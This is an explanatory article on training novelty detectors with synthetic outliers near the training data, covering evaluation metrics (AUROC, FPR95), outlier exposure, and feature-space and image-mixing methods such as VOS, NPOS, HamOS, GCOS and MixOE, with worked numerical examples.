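# Training Novelty Detectors on Synthetic Outliers Close to the Training Data

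## Near-boundary outliers and how novelty detectors are scored

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A novelty detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Inputs from the same distribution as the training set are called in-distribution, and inputs from outside it are outliers, which the detector should flag. Detectors fail most often on outliers that differ only subtly from the training data. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to reduce these failures by creating synthetic outliers just outside the training distribution and training the detector to reject them. Synthetic outliers can be whole images or texts, or only vectors of numbers inside the network.

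Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve "novelty detection" for the case where all the training data form a single unlabelled "normal" class. In open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, the training data have several class labels, which the model must also predict. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that people use the names interchangeably, and "novelty detector" can refer to a detector for any of these tasks.

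### A classifier meets an unseen breed

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, trained an image classifier on 20 dog breeds and then gave it photographs of five others, including the Shiba Inu and the Yorkshire Terrier. The classifier has no output for an unknown breed. Its last step, the softmax, turns its 20 outputs into probabilities that sum to one, so it labels every Shiba Inu as one of the known breeds, sometimes with high confidence. When training started from random weights and dogs of known and unseen breeds were paired at random, the classifier gave the dog of the unseen breed higher confidence in about 39% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

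Starting instead from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lowered the figure to about 11 in 100. This result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some used in the experiment. The researchers deliberately kept the overlap because practitioners would face it too.

The usual training loss does not limit a classifier's confidence on images outside the training set. This loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over the training images. Two networks that give the same probabilities on those images therefore have the same loss, even if one has low confidence on all other images and the other has high confidence. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three bell-shaped clusters of points in a plane, where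 a three-way classifier trained on the points is overconfident in regions far from all three clusters. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) gives the same explanation and proposes adding a second term to the loss for data from outside the distribution.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers by zero, assigns a probability close to 1 to one class when an input is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region, where each class output changes at its own fixed rate. The gap between the fastest-growing output and the others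 then grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same linear part in a region, which holds for practically any trained network.

The theorem does not settle the case of the dogs, though, because a Shiba Inu is not far from other dogs. Images also can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

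### Near shift, far shift and two kinds of boundary

Under near shift, the test outliers resemble the training data, as an unseen dog breed resembles the known ones. Under far shift, they clearly differ, as when an animal classifier is given a handwritten digit. Techapanurak and Okatani also tested far shift, using a separate classifier for 120 dog breeds and photographs of food, birds, cars and plant seedlings as outliers. When training started from pretrained weights, the classifier gave the known dog higher confidence than the outlier in at least 99% of pairs. This fell to between 66% and 76% when training started from random weights, so a poorly trained network can miss even far outliers.

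Two images resemble each other in this sense if the network represents them similarly, even if they look different to a person. Before a network produces its class outputs, it computes a vector of numbers, usually at its second-to-last layer. These numbers are the image's features, and the space of these vectors is the feature space. If two images have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them.

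Training labels help determine which differences that space preserves. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show this for a linear classifier in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. The classifier's weights become zero in every direction along which the class averages do not differ, so it cannot detect an outlier that differs from a known class only in those directions. In their four-dimensional example, the classes differed in two coordinates. For outliers displaced only in the other two, detection was no better than guessing, however large the displacement.

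The same thing happened with real images. Long and colleagues trained one network to name the object in a picture and another, on the same pictures, to name the visual style (painting, sketch and so on). On unseen objects, the first network ranked roughly 70 of 100 pairs correctly, while the second did no better than chance. Nothing in training therefore makes a classifier whose only canine label is "dog" keep the ear shapes and coat textures that would distinguish a new breed, and Long and colleagues argue that the new breed should not count as an outlier for such a classifier. Their extension from linear classifiers to deep networks rests on strong assumptions, such as independent input variables, and they present it as a conceptual guide.

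Papers use "boundary" for both the class boundary, where two known classes are equally likely, and the outer edge of the in-distribution data, sometimes within a page. For example, Du and colleagues place their synthetic outliers "near class boundary" to learn a tighter boundary between known and unknown data.

The three clusters in the plane show how the boundary between classes differs from the outer edge of the data. Midway between two clusters, the softmax splits its probability and confidence is low. A cross between two known breeds might land there, and it would be an outlier if the training set contained no such dogs. The outer edge is on the side of a cluster facing away from the other two, and the classifier can be more confident there than anywhere inside the data. Low confidence is therefore a sign of the class boundary, but an input just past the outer edge may not produce it.

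### Scores from a trained network

A post-hoc score is a novelty score computed from an already trained network, without changing how the network is trained. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest class probability the network assigns to an input. Inputs with a lower maximum are scored as more novel.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement. Write f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for the K class outputs before the softmax. In its simplest form the energy is

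E(x) = −log( exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x) ),

and a higher energy means a more novel input. The point of the change is that the softmax looks only at differences between outputs. Outputs of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) give identical probabilities, with the top class at 0.9999, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind. For a classifier of small photographs, an in-distribution image and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, hardly a difference, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

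They also argue that the energy follows the density of the training data, so that rare inputs get high energies. This argument is less secure than the example, because adding the same constant to all the outputs for an image shifts the energy by that constant but leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Ordinary training therefore does not determine the energy, even on the training images. The score may still work, but the loss alone does not guarantee it.

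A third type of score ignores the class outputs. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each feature vector to length one, measures the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image, and flags the test image if that distance is large. Earlier distance methods modelled the features as a mixture of Gaussians. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, though it still depends on the network having kept the relevant features.

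### AUROC and FPR95 on ten photographs

Suppose a detector scores five photographs of known breeds and five of unseen breeds, and the scores happen to run from 1 to 10:

| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed | known | unseen | known | known | known | unseen | unseen | known | unseen | unseen |

AUROC is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution input. Five outliers and five known dogs make 25 pairs. The outlier with a score of 2 outscores one known dog, those at 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those at 9 and 10 outscore all five. The outlier scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which is an AUROC of 76%. Guessing gives 50%. The pair counts in the experiments above also give AUROCs, so 39 wrong pairs in 100 is an AUROC of 61%.

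FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, and lower is better. With only five known dogs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 8. The outliers at 2, 6 and 7 fall below it, so FPR95 is 60%.

If the odd known dog at 8 scored 5.5 instead, AUROC would rise only from 76% to 84%, but FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%. In a small test, one strange in-distribution image can dominate FPR95, while AUROC averages over all the images. On real data, one measure can also improve while the other gets worse. Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the softmax score with the energy score for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), which lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of outliers from 51.0% to 33.0%. On the set of texture images, FPR95 also improved, but AUROC fell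 from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Some older papers use a different definition of FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it the other way round, as the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Under that definition, the FPR95 for the ten photographs in the table would be 80% instead of 60%. Numbers under the two definitions are not comparable.

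### Outlier exposure

Post-hoc scores take the network as it comes. Outlier exposure changes the training: the network sees a supplied set of outliers and learns to give them low confidence or a high novelty score. For a classifier with k classes, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

average of [ −log f_y(x) ] over in-distribution images + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over supplied outliers.

In this formula f is the vector of class probabilities (after the softmax this time), y is the correct class, and H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′), summed over the classes c. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. With 20 breeds, H is log 20, about 3.0, for an even spread, and about 6.6 when the network puts 0.981 on one breed and 0.001 on each of the others. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

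Liu and colleagues' version for the energy score penalises in-distribution images whose energy rises above one chosen margin and supplied outliers whose energy falls below another.

The gains were large for 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from a huge collection of web images, removed the images that also appear in the CIFAR sets, and tested on kinds of outlier not used in training. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. The variety of the outliers mattered, as a CIFAR-100 classifier that had only CIFAR-10 images as its outliers hardly improved.

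Real outliers work, but suitable ones can be hard to find, in medical imaging for example, and someone has to check that none of them is in fact normal. Researchers also make synthetic outliers to address near shift, because a collection of assorted web images contains few that almost belong to the training set.

### The drop under near shift

Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, measured how much worse detectors perform when the outliers are close to the normal data. They trained detectors on a single CIFAR-10 class, which they treated as normal. In the standard test, the outliers come from the other nine classes. In the near test, they come from the CIFAR-100 class nearest to the normal one, so a detector trained on cats might have to reject tigers instead of cars. Three detectors built on pretrained networks had the following AUROCs.

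| Detector | Outliers from the other nine classes | Outliers from the nearest CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 96.2% | 76.8% |
| MSAD | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 82.3% |

The losses range from 16 to just over 19 points. PANDA went from misranking about 4 in 100 pairs to misranking about 23 in 100.

Part of the drop comes from how the test was built. Mirzae and colleagues identify the nearest class as the one with the lowest AUROC, so the test compares an average over nine classes with the worst result out of a hundred. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the same three detectors reached only 78% to 84% on a dataset of aircraft models, where nobody had picked out the hardest class. Yet they scored above 95% on a dataset of bird species, which look just as alike to a layman. Pretraining may explain the higher scores on birds, if the networks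 had already learned features that separate the species.

These figures describe the detectors of 2022 and are now out of date. The same paper already reported 90.0% on the near test after training on outliers from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The gap still motivated the work that followed.

### Three recipes and a dispute

There are three main recipes for making outliers close to the training data. The first takes the least compute. It samples vectors from the thin tails of the training features, as Du and colleagues do, without producing an image. The second mixes or transforms training images. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) uses this recipe and reports gains on fine-grained outliers where other methods hardly helped. The third takes the most compute and generates whole images or texts meant to look like real novelty. A recipe's synthesis family is the set of all outliers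 it can produce, such as every rotated training image or every sample from a Gaussian tail.

Researchers disagree about what a detector learns from such a family. Some expect that rejecting outliers all around the data forces the network to learn what is normal, so that it will also reject other kinds of novelty. Others think it learns only to recognise what the recipe produces. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a clear case of the second outcome when they used noisy copies of training images as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

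Generated images gave a less clear result. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes a method that trains a classifier alongside an image generator that supplies the outliers. It reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way caught 39.1% of outlying scene photographs, up from 14.0%, while accepting 95% of normal images. But according to Hendrycks and colleagues, that work tuned a new network for each kind of test outlier, using samples of that kind. When they ran the code with default settings and a single network for all tests, average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Adding real, varied outliers raised it to 97.2%.

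Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output of a two-way classifier trained to separate normal data from synthetic outliers comes to depend only on the likelihood ratio, which is the density of normal data at a point divided by the density of outliers there. The recipe for generating outliers determines the denominator. At a point that neither the training data nor the recipe ever reaches, the ratio is undefined, so the detector's score for a Shiba Inu that lands there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

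## The view that outliers at the edge of feature space are enough

The space outside the training data is far too large to fill with outliers, so a detector has to extrapolate to some of it. Several groups of researchers have argued that a thin layer of outliers around the data works as well as filling the space would. Suppose a detector gives low scores to known dog breeds and high scores to a layer of points surrounding them in feature space. The threshold then forms a closed surface between the breeds and the layer. The detector flags both an unseen breed just outside that surface and a handwritten digit far outside it, unless its score falls below the threshold again farther out.

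On this view, the outliers don't need to resemble real inputs, because the detector's score depends only on features. It is simpler to generate feature vectors directly. This takes little compute, needs no outside data, and lets the layer of outliers move as the features change during training.

### A generator with two opposing goals

The idea began with images. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Kimin Lee and colleagues argued that outliers near the data should matter most, partly because they worked better than widely scattered ones in a toy example. They produced such outliers with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. An ordinary GAN learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues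 wanted images slightly outside the data, so they trained the GAN together with the classifier on one objective:

average of [ −log P(y | x) ] over training images
+ β × average of KL(U ‖ P(· | x′)) over generated images
+ average of log D(x) over training images
+ average of log(1 − D(x′)) over generated images.

Here P is the classifier's vector of class probabilities, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and β is a weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For k classes, KL(U ‖ P) equals the term H(U; P) from outlier exposure minus the constant log k. The classifier therefore trains as it would under outlier exposure, with generated images as the outliers.

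The three networks pull on this objective in different ways:

- The classifier lowers the cross-entropy and the KL term, so it learns to name training images correctly and to be undecided about generated ones.
- The discriminator raises the two terms containing D, so it learns to recognise generated images.
- The generator lowers the KL term and log(1 − D(x′)), so it looks for images that leave the classifier undecided but that the discriminator takes for real.

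The generator's two goals conflict by design. Images in the middle of a class pass the discriminator but score poorly on the KL term, because the classifier is confident there. Random noise may leave the classifier uncertain, but the discriminator detects it easily. Images that balance the two goals should lie at the low-density edge of the data.

Nothing guarantees that training finds this compromise. A generator that imitated the data perfectly would train the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on ordinary training images. Once the classifier does this for everything outside the data, the KL term is equally low for all outliers, and only the discriminator keeps the generator close to the data. Lee and colleagues state that training must converge because every step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's steps raise it.

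They did show the intended behaviour on two-dimensional data. With two bell-shaped clusters as training data, an ordinary GAN generated points inside the clusters, while theirs generated points around the edges. However, the classifier in this demonstration had already trained on outliers scattered over a surrounding square, so it could recognise points outside the clusters before the generator started training.

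The gains on real photographs were uneven. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the share of LSUN scene photographs detected rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, but the share of house numbers detected rose only from 13.7% to 25.4%, even with settings tuned on that kind of outlier. The ordinary classifier was a very weak baseline, with an AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, which is worse than guessing.

### Virtual outlier synthesis, step by step

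Du and colleagues dropped the generator. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), models the features of each class as a Gaussian and takes outliers from its tail. They developed it mainly for object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and then classify what is in the box. Each box has its own feature vector h. During training, VOS repeats the following steps.

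1. Store the most recent feature vectors of each class in a queue, with new vectors replacing old ones. The queue held 1,000 vectors per class for PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object.
2. Compute the mean μₖ of each class k, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes by averaging (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over all the stored vectors.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian, N(μₖ, Σ).
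4. Keep the vector with the lowest density in each class and discard the other 9,999.
5. Apply the network's last layer to the vectors that remain, and use the resulting class outputs in an extra loss.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes provides enough data to estimate it. The detector's features have 1,024 dimensions, and 1,000 vectors from a single class can't span that many. A covariance matrix estimated from one class would therefore have no inverse, and the Gaussian density would be undefined. Twenty classes together provide 20,000 vectors, which is enough. However, sharing the covariance assumes that all classes have the same shape, so that the features of cats spread out in the same directions as those of buses.

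The extra loss uses the energy score E, which is higher for more novel inputs. A small network φ turns the energy into a new number, and the loss is

average of log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) over virtual outliers v + average of log(1 + exp(φ(E(x)))) over training objects x.

This is the usual loss for a two-way classifier. A virtual outlier with φ = 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and one with φ = −2 adds about 2.13. For training objects the two values are reversed, so training raises φ on outliers and lowers it on training objects. After training, the detector uses 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))) as the probability that an object is in-distribution. For object detection, the energy also has a learned weight for each class, since some classes are much more common than others.

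Du and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary detection loss. They start using it only after two thirds of training, because the features do not at first form clear clusters that a Gaussian could fit.

### Fewer missed objects

Du and colleagues trained one detector on PASCAL-VOC and another on Berkeley DeepDrive, a set of driving scenes. For the main test, they used photographs from COCO and OpenImages as outliers, after removing by hand any that contained a known class. The table gives FPR95. CSI is an earlier method that also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

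| Method | PASCAL-VOC, COCO outliers | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages outliers | DeepDrive, COCO outliers | DeepDrive, OpenImages outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 70.99% | 73.13% | 80.94% | 79.04% |
| Energy score | 56.89% | 58.69% | 60.06% | 54.97% |
| CSI | 59.91% | 57.41% | 47.10% | 37.06% |
| GAN outliers | 60.93% | 59.97% | 57.03% | 50.61% |
| VOS | 47.53% | 51.33% | 44.27% | 35.54% |

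On PASCAL-VOC with COCO outliers, VOS lowered FPR95 by 9.4 points compared with the energy score alone, while GAN outliers in the style of Lee and colleagues raised it by 4 points. The detector performed its ordinary task as well as before. On the driving scenes, VOS beat CSI by only 1.5 to 3 points, and its results varied by about 2 points between runs.

A comparison with real outliers is perhaps the best evidence for the view. Du and colleagues also trained the detector by outlier exposure on real photographs from OpenImages, and it reached an AUROC of 90.2% on COCO outliers. VOS reached 88.7% without any outside images, compared with 83.7% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. If vectors from the tail of a Gaussian do almost as well as real photographs, realism can't matter much, at least for outliers of this kind.

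However, in another experiment in the paper, Du and colleagues used plain Gaussian noise as the outlying feature vectors, without placing it at the edge of any class. AUROC was 86.0%, which gave nearly half of the full method's gain over the energy score. A good part of the benefit therefore came from training on some kind of outlying vector, and only the rest from putting the vectors at the edge of the data.

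### How far out is the least likely of 10,000?

In two dimensions, the tail of a Gaussian is far from its centre. One unit of distance in any direction here is one standard deviation of the data in that direction. A typical sample is about 1.25 units from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples is about 4.4 units away, three and a half times as far.

Feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions, which changes how samples are distributed around the mean. The squared distance from the mean is the sum of one squared term per dimension, each averaging 1. With 512 dimensions the sum is about 512, so a typical sample is about √512 ≈ 22.6 units from the mean. Chance variations in the 512 terms largely cancel, so the distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Almost all samples therefore lie in a thin shell, and practically none are near the mean. The least likely of 10,000 samples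 is about 25.3 units from the mean, only 12% farther than a typical one.

The density at the synthetic outlier is about 10²⁸ times lower than at a typical sample, because density falls so steeply in high dimensions that a small step outwards can reduce it to a tiny fraction of its typical value. The outlier would not look strange in any single dimension, because it is only 12% farther from the mean than a typical sample, and that difference is spread over all 512 dimensions. Among 1,000 real feature vectors from the same Gaussian, the farthest would be about 24.9 units from the mean, so the synthetic outlier is barely beyond it.

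For the 1,024 dimensions of VOS's object detector, the typical distance is 32.0 and the least likely sample's distance is about 34.7, a difference of 8%. A simple sampling rule therefore produces the desired thin layer of outliers close to the data. But these outliers are hard to distinguish from real features, and small errors in the fitted Gaussian can determine whether they fall inside or outside the data.

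Du and colleagues also tried keeping more than one sample per class. In their tuning experiments, where the outliers were PASCAL-VOC photographs with added speckle noise, keeping the ten least likely samples instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%. The least likely sample is about 34.7 units out and the tenth about 34.2, a difference that seems too small to explain the drop. FPR95 also varied unevenly, from 69.7% with four samples to 57.6% with five and 74.0% with six. Much of this is probably variation between training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence for keeping only the most extreme sample.

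### Why the energy score cannot enclose a class

The argument for a thin layer assumes that training can produce a closed surface around the data. Training with VOS's loss can't produce one in the feature space where VOS places its outliers, because the class outputs are linear functions of the feature vector, one for each of the 20 classes. Moving a point at right angles to all 20 weight vectors changes neither the outputs nor the energy computed from them. A space of 1,024 dimensions has at least 1,004 independent directions of this kind, so a point can move arbitrarily far from the data along them and keep the same score.

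Even in the remaining directions, the energy can't be lower inside a cluster than on all sides of it. The energy is minus the log of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which makes it concave, so along a straight line it can never fall and then rise. If two virtual outliers on opposite sides of the "dog" cluster both have an energy above the threshold, so does every point on the line between them, including points in the middle of the cluster. As long as φ increases with energy, the loss can't push up the scores of outliers on all sides without also pushing up those of the dogs.

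This is consistent with the measured gains but suggests another explanation for them. The loss also trains the layers that compute the features, and it can change those layers so that real objects get lower energies and new kinds of object end up elsewhere in feature space. Real features also differ from a Gaussian in more than their distance from the mean, and training may make use of these differences. Either way, VOS works by changing the network's features, and it is misleading to picture it as drawing a boundary around each class.

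### Outliers without a Gaussian

The later methods still use a thin layer but find it differently. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, removed the assumption that each class is Gaussian. If the features of a class form a crescent, for example, a fitted Gaussian also covers the hollow, and its tail begins in the wrong place.

Their method, NPOS, estimates density with the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier. It measures this distance within each class, with k usually between 300 and 400, and takes the 200 to 300 vectors per class with the largest distances as the edge of the data. Around each of these vectors, it draws many candidates from a small Gaussian (1,000 in the main experiment) and keeps those farthest from their k-th neighbour. NPOS uses this Gaussian only to take small random steps, not to model the shape of the class.

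Tao and colleagues also changed the classifier. Each class has a prototype, a single vector representing it, and the training loss pulls an image's features towards its class's prototype. A small network learns to separate real features from synthetic outliers, but the detector doesn't use it after training. The final score is a softmax over the similarities between an image and the prototypes. The outliers can therefore help only by changing the features, as the geometry above suggests for VOS.

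To see how much the new sampling contributed, the researchers gave VOS the same classification loss as NPOS and called the result VOS+. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on plants, scenes and textures. Average FPR95 was 19.2% for VOS, 15.1% for VOS+ and 5.8% for NPOS. VOS+ and NPOS differ only in how they make outliers, so the gap between them is strong evidence that the shape of the layer matters.

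Other results in the same paper weaken it somewhat. Over five runs, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 7.4%, still far better than VOS at 18.3%. But with 600 candidates per edge point instead of 1,000, its FPR95 was 19.3%, worse than that of VOS+, and with 1,400 it was 10.6%. Depending on a setting like this is a drawback for a method that should work without knowing the outliers in advance. NPOS also needs the compact classes that its classification loss produces. With ordinary cross-entropy, its FPR95 was 17.9%, the same as for the nearest-neighbour score on a network trained without outliers.

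On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS's lead over VOS+ shrank to 3.4 points (37.9% against 41.3%). NPOS did better on plants and textures but worse on both sets of scene photographs, and the two methods' average AUROC differed by no more than a tenth of a point.

### Between the classes or beyond them

NPOS and VOS both start from where a class thins out, in any direction. Two newer methods are designed to sample from specific regions, which are opposite to each other. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for outliers between neighbouring classes. They criticise earlier methods for producing outliers that are too much alike, and their two-dimensional map of the features shows some VOS outliers inside the clusters of real data. Such maps distort distances, so this isn't proof, but it is plausible because VOS checks each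 sample only against the class it came from.

Their method, HamOS, keeps all features on a sphere of radius one. For a pair of neighbouring classes, it starts at the midpoint between their centres and moves away in a series of jumps, each starting where the last one ended. Such a series is a Markov chain. The novelty of a point z is the average of its distances to the k-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes, and the chain follows a landscape whose height is

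U(z) = −log(novelty of z).

The higher a point's novelty, the lower it sits in this landscape. For each jump, HamOS gives the point a random push and computes how it would roll over the landscape along the surface of the sphere. The place where it stops is the next candidate. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, makes long jumps that still tend to end on low ground, so it rejects few candidates. To keep the chain from moving into real data, HamOS also rejects any candidate whose estimated density under a known class is much higher than at the starting midpoint.

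HamOS also uses the chain's intermediate points as outliers, and the chain doesn't need to converge. Early points are close to the two classes and later ones tend to be farther away, so one chain supplies both difficult and easy outliers. The final score is the distance to the nearest training features. Unlike a threshold on the energy, a threshold on this distance encloses the training data, and it would do so even without synthetic outliers.

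Li and Zhang also retested the earlier methods by fine-tuning pretrained networks. Their table includes CIDER, which pulls each class together and pushes the classes apart but uses no outliers. HamOS uses the same loss for its features, so CIDER is the closest thing to a control. The figures are average FPR95.

| Method | Synthetic outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
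| VOS | yes | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| CIDER | no | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| NPOS | yes | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | yes | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS had the lowest FPR95 on all three datasets, but CIDER alone achieved most of the improvement over VOS on the CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 26 points lower with CIDER than with VOS, and adding HamOS's outliers lowered it by another 6. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were 9 and 3 points.

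The older methods also did poorly in the retest. On CIFAR-10, VOS did no better than the energy score on a network trained without outliers (41.9%), and its results had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. NPOS had beaten VOS by 27 points on CIFAR-100 in Tao and colleagues' experiments, but in the retest it led by 7, and on ImageNet it fell behind. The two groups used different networks and somewhat different outliers. Even so, the ranking changed too much to show which way of sampling is best.

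Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that a classifier is most dangerous on the side of a class facing away from neighbouring classes, where it is confident despite having seen no data. Their method, GCOS, places outliers at this outer edge, whereas HamOS places them near the class boundary.

GCOS finds the outer edge through directions in which the data hardly vary. For each class, it computes the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in order of size. It sets aside the components that together explain 90% of the variance and picks a direction v from the rest. The outlier is

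z = μ + αv,

where μ is the class mean and α sets how far to go, with a random sign. Real images almost never differ from the mean in such a direction, so even a modest step leads to a place where no real image would be.

To choose α, GCOS measures how far held-out images of the same class are from the mean, using squared distance in standard units, and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. It then searches for the two values of α that would put an outlier at exactly these distances, and picks α at random between them. The outliers therefore lie in a shell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of distance for real images. The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a statistical method with guaranteed error rates, but Karzanov and Detyniecki note that the guarantee doesn't apply because the network keeps changing during training.

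By total distance, the GCOS shell is closer to the data than VOS's outliers. The main classifier used with GCOS has 128 features. If these were exactly Gaussian, the shell would run from about 12.5 to 13.0 standard units from the mean, while the least likely of 10,000 Gaussian samples would be about 14 units out. But a Gaussian sample's distance comes from all 128 dimensions, whereas a GCOS outlier's comes from a single direction. The outlier is more than 12 standard deviations from the mean along that direction, where real images rarely exceed 3. Total distance doesn't reflect this difference, so "close to the data" means different things for the two methods.

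GCOS then trains the network to give each outlier a higher energy than real images, by a margin that adjusts to the spread of the real images' scores. But the energy can't fall and then rise along a line, so the outliers at μ + αv and μ − αv can't both have a higher energy than the class mean. Again, the network can reduce the loss only by changing its features or by lowering the energy of real images relative to the mean.

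On four datasets chosen to test near shift, GCOS had a higher average AUROC than VOS and several other methods, but the comparison did not include NPOS or HamOS. GCOS did less well on the benchmark from the VOS paper. With PASCAL-VOC as training data, its FPR95 was 51.3% on COCO outliers, compared with 47.5% for VOS, and 60.7% on OpenImages outliers, compared with 58.7% for the plain energy score.

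Karzanov and Detyniecki also trained CIFAR classifiers with VOS's loss and changed only the outliers, which isolates the effect of placement. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian outliers gave a higher average AUROC (90.8%) than GCOS outliers (88.3%). On CIFAR-100, both gave 80.8%. Most of the test outliers in these experiments were scenes and textures, for which the outer edge may matter less than for a new breed of dog. Still, moving the layer from a Gaussian tail to carefully chosen directions didn't help here, as it should have if a tight layer were what made these methods work.

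## The view that mixed or transformed training images are enough

Outliers made from the training images are attractive mainly because they pass through every layer of the network. A vector sampled in feature space enters near the end, so the earlier layers never process it. If we turn a photograph of a dog on its side, the colours, coat and outline all survive, so a network can't use colour or texture to tell the turned copy from the original. It has to learn how dogs usually stand and where the ground usually is.

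A photograph of a bicycle would teach the network far less, because it differs from a dog so much that crude features are enough to separate the two. Supporters of this view expect a network trained on altered copies to learn detailed features of normal images, and expect those features to help detect other kinds of outlier too. Most versions also need no outside data or image generator.

### Mixing two images and their labels

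Mixing began as a way to train better ordinary classifiers. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, took two random training images, xᵢ and xⱼ, and trained the network on the blend

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with the label ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Each y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a small α makes most blends nearly identical to one of the two images. An equal blend of a beagle and a terrier has the label "half beagle, half terrier", so the network learns to change its probabilities steadily along the line from one image to the other. Training on these blends lowered the error of one CIFAR-10 classifier from 5.6% to 4.2%.

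For novelty detection, mixup mainly lowers confidence between classes, where confidence is often fairly low already. Mixup does little to lower confidence at the outer edge of the data, because each blend lies between the two images it came from.

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* replaces the second training image with an auxiliary outlier, such as a photograph from the web. The method, MixOE for short, trains on

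x̃ = mix(x_in, x_out, λ), with the label ỹ = λy_in + (1 − λ)U,

where U spreads the probability evenly over the known classes. The "linear" version blends the pixels, and the "cut" version pastes a rectangle from the outlier into the training image. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on training images plus β times the cross-entropy on mixtures. With λ fixed at 0, this is plain outlier exposure.

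Suppose a classifier for 20 dog breeds is trained on a blend of a beagle photograph and a bicycle photograph, with λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first picture and 100 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the result looks like a beagle with a faint bicycle over it. Its label assigns 0.7 + 0.3/20 = 0.715 to the beagle and 0.015 to each of the other 19 breeds. Outputting exactly these probabilities gives the lowest possible cross-entropy, about 1.44. Putting 0.981 on the beagle and 0.001 on each other breed gives 1.98, and an even spread gives 3.00. Training on this image therefore penalises near-certainty about the beagle, though less than it penalises an even spread.

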